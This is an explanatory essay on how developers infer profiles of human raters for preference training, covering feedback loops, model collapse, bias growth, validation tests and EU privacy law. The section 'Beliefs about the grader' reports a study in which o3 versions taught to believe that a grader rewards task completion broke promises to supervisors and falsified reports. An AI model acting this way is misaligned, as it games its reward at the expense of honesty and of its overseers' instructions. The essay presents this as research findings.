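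Some evidence suggests that real people adapt to models in this way. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) cites hiring experiments in which people working with a moderately biased system mirrored its racial preferences almost exactly. The paper argues that such decisions later return as training data and make the next model more biased, but the hiring experiments cover only the first half of that cycle. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) found that the variety of concepts in real chatbot conversations fell when new model versions came out. The paper calls this partial support for the idea that feedback between people and models entrenches false beliefs.

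Many developers repeatedly retrain the reward model on new human ratings, a practice called iterative RLHF, which ought to correct the model's mistakes. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes how this can fail. The assistant writes the answers that people rate, so it influences what the next reward model learns. Standard training doesn't account for this influence and pushes the assistant toward whatever the current reward model overrates. Developers then retrain the reward model mostly on those answers, which can reinforce the original error.

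Gauthier and colleagues calculate what an assistant would aim for if its training took the influence into account:

effective reward = current score + effect of the answer on later scores

An assistant trained on this sum would avoid overrated answers, since new ratings would lower their scores. The researchers approximate the second term with a penalty, and a small Llama model trained with it gave better answers than one trained the usual way. In their tests on small neural networks, the failure was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. A reward model that relies on the guess "busy professional who values efficiency" might be too simple if the person wants efficiency on household questions and detail on medical ones.

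### Model collapse and rare kinds of rater

Most research on training loops concerns generated text and images, not raters. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) compared several ways of mixing original, fresh and generated data over successive model generations. The best-known study, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), defines model collapse as a process in which generated data pollute the next generation's training set. The models first lose information about rare cases. Later, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

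Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on encyclopedia text, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and continued for nine generations. They measured perplexity on real text, where higher is worse. The first model scored 34, and training on generated data added 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly, although those models also trained for twice as long.

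Rare cases can disappear even if every model copies its training data perfectly, because a finite sample may miss them. Suppose a developer represents raters with 100 profiles at a time, and one type of rater makes up 1% of the population. A random draw of 100 profiles contains nobody of that type with probability

0.99^100 ≈ 37%

If each new set of profiles is drawn at random from the previous set and replaces it, a type missing from one set can't return. A type that survives one round faces a similar risk of being lost in the next, and the chance of losing the type within five rounds is about 73%. This can happen without any stereotype, even if every model in the chain works correctly.

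Common types are much safer. The chance that two randomly picked profiles differ in type falls by an average of 1% a round, so it would take 69 rounds to halve. Eventually only one type remains, and each type's chance of being the one left equals its original share. A type that starts at 40% would therefore vanish 60% of the time, but hardly any developer would run the loop long enough to see it. A language model can also reintroduce a lost type from its general knowledge of people, which a strict resampling process can't do.

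The usual reply to warnings about collapse is that developers keep their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained series of small language models on children's stories. The error on test stories rose steadily when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to all the earlier data.

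They also explain the difference mathematically for a simple linear model. With replacement, each round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. With accumulation, each round's new data are a smaller share of the whole, and the added errors shrink in the pattern 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, so the total never exceeds 1.65 times the error from the first round.

Accumulation worked less well for pictures of faces, where the error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement. The generated faces kept major differences such as gender but seemed to lose minor ones such as glasses. If rater profiles behaved similarly, they might still distinguish people who like short answers from people who like long ones, but lose the person who wants plain words because English is their third language.

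Other researchers seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves that collapse generally persists when developers mix real and synthetic data, unless the synthetic share shrinks toward zero. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trace much of the disagreement to definitions. They found eight meanings of "model collapse" in 28 papers, ranging from any increase in error to an increase without limit. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted it as a case where collapse was avoided.

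Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most catastrophic predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, especially deleting all earlier data. Schaeffer also co-wrote the study on accumulation, so the two papers aren't independent. But even these critics regard the loss of rare data as a real threat, and note that it could affect marginalised groups most. For someone collecting ratings, this loss matters more than whether the whole model fails.

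Later theory attaches conditions to this reassurance. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation can prevent collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero, if certain standard assumptions hold. It also constructs artificial cases that violate those assumptions and in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that researchers should study a single series of training runs instead of averaging over many, because a developer can usually afford only one. An average could look fine even if the models in most individual series had stopped representing a type of rater.

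Keeping old data slows correction when the old data contain a mistake. Hardt analyses a data pool that starts with some error and grows by fixed amounts of real and generated data each round. If 20% of the additions are real, the error eventually falls in proportion to t^−0.2, where t is the number of rounds, so halving it takes 32 times as many rounds. If the developer instead trains each round only on new data with the same 20% real share, the error halves about every three rounds.

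So accumulation preserves both the rare raters and the wrong guesses already in the pool. It can't add a type of rater that the first draw missed, which happens 37% of the time in the example. Adding that type requires recruiting new people. A second independent draw of 100 real raters would reduce the chance of missing the type both times to 13%.

### Bias over five generations

Research on model collapse mostly measures quality and variety, but training a model repeatedly on its own output can also strengthen social stereotypes. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested this with 27,752 real biographies from 28 occupations and a language model with half a billion parameters. They first trained the model on the real biographies. They then used it to generate synthetic biographies, trained it on those, and repeated the cycle five times.

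The researchers varied two things. The model either continued the openings of real biographies or wrote new biographies after reading three examples. In each round, the researchers trained either the latest model or an earlier version on the new text. After each round, the model chose between two related occupations, such as nurse and physician, for real biographies it hadn't seen. The table shows how unequally it recognised men's and women's occupations, with 0 meaning no difference. It also shows the model's final score on MMLU, a general knowledge test on which it scored 42.1% before the loop began.

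| Training and source of text | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Final MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model, real openings | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 | 32.1% |
| Latest model, three examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 | 24.6% |
| Earlier model, real openings | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 | 39.1% |
| Earlier model, three examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 | 37.3% |

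The gender gap widened in the first round in all four versions, before general ability had fallen much. These early results support Proskurina and colleagues' conclusion that bias can grow before the usual signs of collapse appear. They also point out that perplexity kept improving as the gap widened, but they measured perplexity on each round's training text, so the improvement may only mean that generated text is easier to predict.

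The evidence that bias compounds from one generation to the next is weaker. With real openings and the earlier model as the starting point, nearly all of the increase came in the first round. With three examples and continued training, the gap widened for two rounds and then returned almost to where it began. By then, the model's MMLU score was no better than random guessing, so it may have lost the stereotype along with its general knowledge.

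Other measures of bias were also inconsistent. In the version with the largest gap, a score for uneven treatment of gendered phrases doubled from 0.51 to 1.02, while the share of cases in which the model preferred a stereotyped sentence rose from 57.8% to 61.3%, then fell to 55.6%. The occupation gap had already risen from 10.3 to 13.2 during the initial training on real biographies, so some of the later increase may come from further training on this kind of text rather than from the loop.

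The experiment makes it plausible that a link in inferred profiles, such as "nurses want a gentle tone", could grow stronger when models train on each other's output. But it covers only one small model, one language, and gender and occupation, and the model wrote biographies and didn't rate anything.

### Beliefs about the grader

A model in training may also form beliefs about whoever judges it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied whether such beliefs affect behaviour. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of a capability training run that included no safety training. An automated grader scored the model's outputs during the run, and the researchers wanted to know whether the model had learned to do what its developers intended or what it believed the grader would reward.

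These two aims normally lead to the same behaviour, so the researchers made them conflict. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described only what the grader and leaders wanted, so neither copy had examples of model behaviour to imitate. If the model follows the grader, the first copy should favour finishing the task and the second should favour honesty.

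In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it can't finish its programming task without the tool. A copy of the late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points early in training to 78 points late in training. The researchers found the same pattern in a test about falsifying regulatory reports.

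They also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, in 14 settings. On average, later versions sided more with the grader against users and developers. Preferences changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and company leaders. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on short programming problems and the promise task, but results were mixed on two of the other main tests, and the researchers don't know why.

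This is strong evidence that a trained model can act on a false belief about its judge, but it is not evidence about guesses concerning individual raters. The grader was an automated process with one supposed preference, not a person with a job and a history. The researchers planted the belief, whereas a model that writes profiles infers its beliefs from someone's choices. They then measured the model's behaviour without training it further with the grader, so no new feedback could confirm or correct the belief.

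The result still suggests how an assistant could narrow raters' choices without anyone writing a profile of them. If it learned to expect raters who like short answers, it might write short answers for all of them. Raters who wanted more detail would then rarely see longer answers, so they would have few chances to change that expectation by rating them higher.

### No test of the full loop

No published experiment seems to have tested self-confirming bias with inferred rater profiles from start to finish. Such an experiment would infer profiles from real people's choices, train a model on those profiles, collect new choices influenced by that model, and infer the profiles again. A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found studies of separate parts of this loop but none of the whole loop.

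The closest study is *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026). In one experiment, a language model plays a user who comments on an assistant's answers, and the assistant is continuously updated on this feedback. The researchers wrote the simulated users' personas themselves. One is an "engaged" learner who gives only positive feedback, and another is a "practical" user who values useful, easy-to-follow explanations.

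Neither persona is a guess about a real person, so neither can be inaccurate, and the simulator stays fixed while the assistant changes. The experiment can therefore show how repeated feedback from an imagined user affects an assistant, but not whether the assistant's answers would make a false description of a real user look increasingly true.

In the invented model, the outcome depends on how strongly simulated raters exaggerate a real leaning from one round to the next, and on what share of each round's labels comes from people. No one has measured either quantity, at least for inferred profiles. Without these measurements, a developer can't tell whether a wrong guess about short answers would fade within a few rounds or settle at 89%.

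## How to test a profile before training on it

A wrong guess about a rater does the least harm if a developer catches it before training on it. Training on the guess hasn't yet affected the answers the rater chooses between, so the rater's choices can still be evidence against the guess.

### A sequence of comparisons

In the basic test, a judge model predicts the same held-out ratings several times, each time with different information about the rater. The accuracies in this table are invented.

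| What the judge reads | Accuracy | Error that this comparison can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the rater | 60% | The profile adds nothing, or does harm |
| An irrelevant profile of equal length | 61% | The gain comes from changing the prompt |
| Another rater's profile | 65% | The profile would suit almost anyone |
| The rater's own profile | 66% | |
| The rater's past ratings | 68% | Writing the profile lost information |

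Of the six-point gain from using the rater's own profile instead of no profile, one point comes from adding any text at all, four from statements that suit most raters, and one from information specific to this rater. A developer who compared only those two conditions would attribute all six points to personalisation. A single description of a typical rater would provide most of the gain without profiling anybody.

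The irrelevant profile can be a placebo like those Schäfer and colleagues used, with details such as a star sign. They drew the details at random for each prompt, which stops one odd detail from skewing the whole result.

Swapping profiles at random exposes generic ones, but a developer can learn more by choosing whose profiles to swap. If two nurses rate differently and the judge predicts each nurse's ratings as well from the other's profile as from their own, the profiles probably contain little beyond a stereotype of nurses. If swapping profiles between people with opposite tastes doesn't affect the judge's accuracy either, the judge may be ignoring the profiles.

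Small differences take a lot of data to confirm. If a rater's own profile and a stranger's lead to different predictions on 10% of comparisons, distinguishing a one-percentage-point advantage in accuracy from chance takes about 3,800 independent comparisons. Ratings from one person aren't independent, so the developer should calculate the uncertainty by resampling raters rather than individual ratings.

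The comparison with past ratings is fair only if the profile comes from those same ratings. If the ratings predict better than the profile, only the profile's practical advantages can justify using it.

Testing a profile on ratings that weren't used to write it shows whether it merely restates the choices it was based on. All the pairs from one conversation should be kept together, either in the test set or in the data used to write the profile, because they may reflect a single judgment. If the developer also trains the judge, its training data should leave out some raters. Otherwise, the judge could learn the habits of particular people and only appear to be using their profiles. Sorensen and colleagues repeated their test with five random splits of the raters, which shows how much the result depends on which raters are held out.

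The developer should then report the results by group, and separately for people who differ from their group's average. For example, if 80% of nurses share the group's usual tastes, a profile could raise accuracy from 60% to 70% for them but lower it from 60% to 45% for the rest. Overall accuracy for nurses would still rise to 65%, hiding the 15-point loss for one nurse in five. The developer should use earlier ratings to decide who is atypical, because people selected for making surprising held-out choices will look hard to predict whatever their profile contains.

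A profile can pass all these tests and still give the wrong occupation or motive, since another description might predict the same choices. To check an identity guess directly, the developer has to ask the rater. Sun and colleagues found that self-audits were unreliable for comparing models, so asking the model is a poor substitute.

### Replacing a rater with a model

Developers who use profiles to generate extra ratings also need to know whether a simulated rating is as good as one from another person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to decide. At least three people and the model rate the same 50 to 100 items. The developer leaves out one person at a time and checks, for each item, whether the model or that person agrees better with the remaining people. A tie counts for both. The model beats the person if

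share of items where the model does at least as well > share where the person does at least as well − ε

and the difference is statistically significant. The allowance, ε, reflects the lower cost of the model. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people, after a correction for running several tests.

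For example, the model might do at least as well as one rater on 82 of 100 comparisons, while she does at least as well as the model on 85. Her three-point lead is within the ten-point allowance for crowd workers, but the difference from that allowance isn't significant (p is about 0.11), so the model doesn't beat her. If she were an expert, the same ratings would give a p-value of about 0.002 and the model would win. The result therefore depends heavily on how much quality a developer will give up to save money.

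Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on every dataset except MT-Bench. MT-Bench, in which experts compare chatbot conversations, is the dataset most like the preference data used in training. However, the models date from 2024.

The original test needs the same people to rate all the items, but in many preference datasets a large pool of people contributes a few ratings each. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human ratings for each and replaces one with the model's. The model passes if the mixed panels disagree at most 10% more than the human ones. On MultiPref, human agreement was 0.28, so disagreement was 0.72 and agreement could fall by 0.072, to about 0.21. Agreement rose to 0.33 with ratings from Gemini 3.1 Pro and fell to 0.14 with ratings from the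 small Gemma 3 4B.

Across 20 datasets and 18 models, 71 of 201 combinations passed with the standard prompt, and 95 passed with each model's best prompt. The dataset mattered more than the model or the prompt, so a pass on one task is little reason to trust a model on another.

Both tests measure agreement with the judgment that raters share. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, the best possible judge under their test gives the majority's verdict. Such a judge easily beats a rater with unusual tastes, although she is the person a profile ought to help most. Passing can justify replacing a typical rater, but it is not evidence that a profile describes a particular one.

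Omar and colleagues offer two variants of the test for developers who care about differences between raters. In the first, developers run the test separately within each group. On DICES, four models passed with all raters combined, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in each of 13 demographic groups; the other three failed among Latinx raters. The second also fails a model that makes the panel agree too much, so it can detect flattening.

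Neither variant helps much if people barely agree with each other. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass the test once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using it only when agreement is 0.2 or above. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs have lower agreement than that.

### Correcting an estimate with 200 real answers

Imperfect profiles can still help a developer estimate how common a preference is. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many cheap predictions with a few real answers:

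corrected estimate = model's average for the large group − (model's average for the small group − real average for the small group)

Suppose a model predicts that 70% of 10,000 raters prefer short answers. The developer asks another 200 raters directly. The model predicts 68% for these 200, but only 52% report the preference. The model has overestimated by 16 points, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 16, or 54%.

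The standard error, which measures the uncertainty from sampling, is

√(variance of the model's errors / 200 + variance of its predictions / 10,000)

This formula requires the 200 to be a random sample of the same population, and the model must not have learned from their answers. The percentages alone don't determine the variance of the model's errors. If the model wrongly predicts that 40 of the 200 prefer short answers and that eight prefer long ones, the variance is 48/200 − 0.16², or 0.214, and the standard error is 3.3 points. The 95% interval then runs from about 47.5% to 60.5%, so the developer still can't be sure that most raters prefer short answers.

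The 200 real answers alone would give an estimate of 52% with a standard error of 3.5 points. The 10,000 predictions therefore add about as much precision as 28 more real answers would. If the model were wrong about 60 of the 200 instead, the standard error would be 3.7 points, and the developer would do better to ignore the model.

*PPI++* (2023) presents a version that avoids this problem by giving the predictions less weight when they are poor. With 48 errors, the best weight is about 0.57, which gives an estimate of 53% and a standard error of 3.0 points. With 60 errors, the standard error is 3.2 points, which is still lower than with the real answers alone.

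*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of correction on personas that a model wrote from people's earlier survey answers. Four language models used the personas to answer three questions about diet, the economy and politics. Without correction, the estimated averages were off by a mean of 51%. The plain correction with 100 real answers cut the error to 9%, but was only as precise as about 64 real answers. The weighted version cut the error to 5% and was as precise as about 107 real answers, so most of the benefit came from the real answers.

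The correction changes the total but not the individual profiles. In the example, about 7,000 profiles still contain a preference for short answers, and at the assumed error rate roughly 2,060 of them are wrong. Randomly rewriting profiles until only 54% favoured short answers would fix the total, but it would also make many correct profiles wrong.

Corrected estimates for small groups are much less certain. If only 20 of the 200 raters are nurses, the standard error for nurses is about ten points. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) concludes that the sample size needed depends on the subgroup, the response rate and how much people's answers vary. Adding more models is no substitute for asking people. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) cites a study of six models in which agreement could hide shared errors. A developer who retrains repeatedly also needs new answers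 from people each time, because an error can grow if too small a share of the ratings is human.

### Asking raters about themselves

Developers can reduce their reliance on guesses by asking raters for reasons as they rate. This takes much longer than recording clicks, and the reasons can be unreliable.

Many explanations from one person are more informative than a single one. Chen and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise which of four annotators had written an explanation, after removing much of the effect of its subject matter. The classifiers were right 57% of the time with one explanation and 96% with the average of 50, compared with 25% for guessing. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore learn more from short explanations of many comparisons than from long explanations of a few.

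Raters could also edit their own profiles, since they know things that their clicks can't reveal. But editing takes time, and some raters will approve a flattering or vague description. A person's self-description is also not always the best guide for a model. *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 employees of one large organisation. The ASPECT system used a language model to read 90 days of each person's meeting transcripts and chats and score the person on 92 statements about communication style. The participants scored themselves on the same statements.

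Each participant then ranked three unlabelled replies to each of ten workplace situations by how well they matched the way the participant would communicate. Replies based on the inferred profile came first in 42.5% of cases. Replies based on the participant's self-reported scores came first in 25%, less often than replies written with no personal information (32.5%).

The inferred profiles had an advantage in the comparison, because the model received excerpts from the person's real conversations along with those profiles but not with the self-reports. The excerpts alone may explain the difference. The study was also about how people write, which may differ from what they like to read. Shang and colleagues note that someone who writes long emails may still want concise answers from an AI. The result is a good reason not to assume that self-description is best, but it doesn't show that inferred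 profiles of raters would be better.

The inferred profiles were not especially accurate either. They differed from participants' own scores by an average of 1.39 points on a five-point scale, and greatly overrated how precise people were. When participants reviewed the profiles alongside the evidence, they accepted the model's assessment outright in 141 of 411 cases, rejected it in 142, compromised in 42, and adopted the model's score in 31. The other 55 cases were unclear.

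Shang and colleagues see many of these changes as people correcting a biased view of themselves. Some participants' comments fit that explanation, such as one from a person who had forgotten making colleagues laugh. But a confident score with quotations attached could also lead someone to abandon a correct opinion. The study used the unedited profiles to write the replies, so it did not test whether editing helps.

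A developer could keep both the original profile and the version the rater edited, and test how well each predicts later ratings. If the edited version predicts worse, the rater isn't necessarily wrong. Someone may keep clicking on short answers but want longer ones because they are trying to learn, so the developer should ask the rater before rejecting the edit.

### Storing guesses with their uncertainty

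Profiles can also contain several weighted guesses instead of one. In the earlier wine-stain example, twenty short choices left a busy expert and a second-language reader equally likely, at 47% each, with 6% for a novice. Weighting each type's chance of picking a short technical answer over a longer plain one gives

0.47 × 0.8 + 0.47 × 0.2 + 0.06 × 0.3 = 49%

A profile containing only "busy expert" would give a probability of 80%, which is far too confident. The developer can also use the weighted version to see which comparison would be most useful to collect next. It needs a separate prediction for each guess, so three guesses take roughly three times as much computation. The weights still reflect the model's assumptions about people, and the true explanation may not be among the guesses.

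With less work, the developer can label each statement in a profile as reported by the rater, observed in the ratings or inferred by a model, and note which ratings it came from. If a model guessed that a rater is a nurse and she says she isn't, the developer can find and delete everything that followed from that guess. These records take effort to maintain, particularly if another model later condenses the profile and drops the labels. Deleting a guess from the profile also doesn't remove it from an assistant that has already learned from it.

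The simplest precaution is to limit profiles to preferences about the task, such as "usually prefers short answers to household questions". This takes almost no effort and leaves out most guesses about identity. But such a profile is little help with new subjects, where a correct guess about someone's values might have been useful. Task preferences can also still reveal a person's group indirectly. Sorensen and colleagues suggest easing privacy concerns by assigning raters to a few shared profiles, though this can make the profiles somewhat less accurate.

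### Consent and sensitive inferences

Someone who agrees to compare chatbot answers may not expect a company to work out their politics, religion or values from their choices. A developer should explain these inferences before collecting ratings and let people refuse without losing work. Even then, raters who depend on the income may not feel free to say no.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to data about matters such as health, religion, ethnicity and political views. In a 2022 case about officials' declarations of interests, the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection covers data that indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation. A model's guess that a rater is "economically conservative" could therefore be protected too, even if nobody asked the rater about politics.

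The European Commission has proposed loosening the GDPR for AI. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes one proposed change that would confirm "legitimate interests" as a legal basis for developing AI, and another that would create an exception for sensitive data that end up in training sets. A developer would struggle to argue that this exception covers a rater's religion if it had a model infer that religion on purpose. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, a draft from the Council of the EU appears to drop a proposed change to the definition of personal data. Profiles may therefore still fall under the GDPR even if they identify raters by number instead of name.

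Stricter rules apply to platform work, meaning paid work that people get through a digital platform. Article 7 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) bars platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to infer workers' ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, health, or emotional or psychological state from personal data, among other things. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to Lexgo's *New EU Directive Impacting Digital Platforms and Individuals Working for Them* (2024). Mondaq, a legal news site, notes that the directive covers people working in the EU wherever the platform is based.

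The directive is more likely to cover paid raters on a crowd-work site than volunteers on Chatbot Arena, though coverage of a given project depends on the directive's definitions. A system that infers that a rater was tired or stressed and gives her ratings less weight looks especially risky, because it combines a guess about her mental state with a decision about her work. The case is less clear for a profile used only to train an assistant.

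Privacy rules also complicate testing, because a developer must know raters' ethnicity or religion to report results by those groups. Digital Policy Alert records a provisional agreement in May 2026 to amend the EU's AI Act, and the amendment would allow some processing of sensitive data to detect bias. Whatever the final rules are, the developer can ask volunteers to state their group for testing only and store the answers apart from their profiles. Having a model guess the missing groups would be a poor substitute, because the test would then depend on the same kind of inference it is meant to check.
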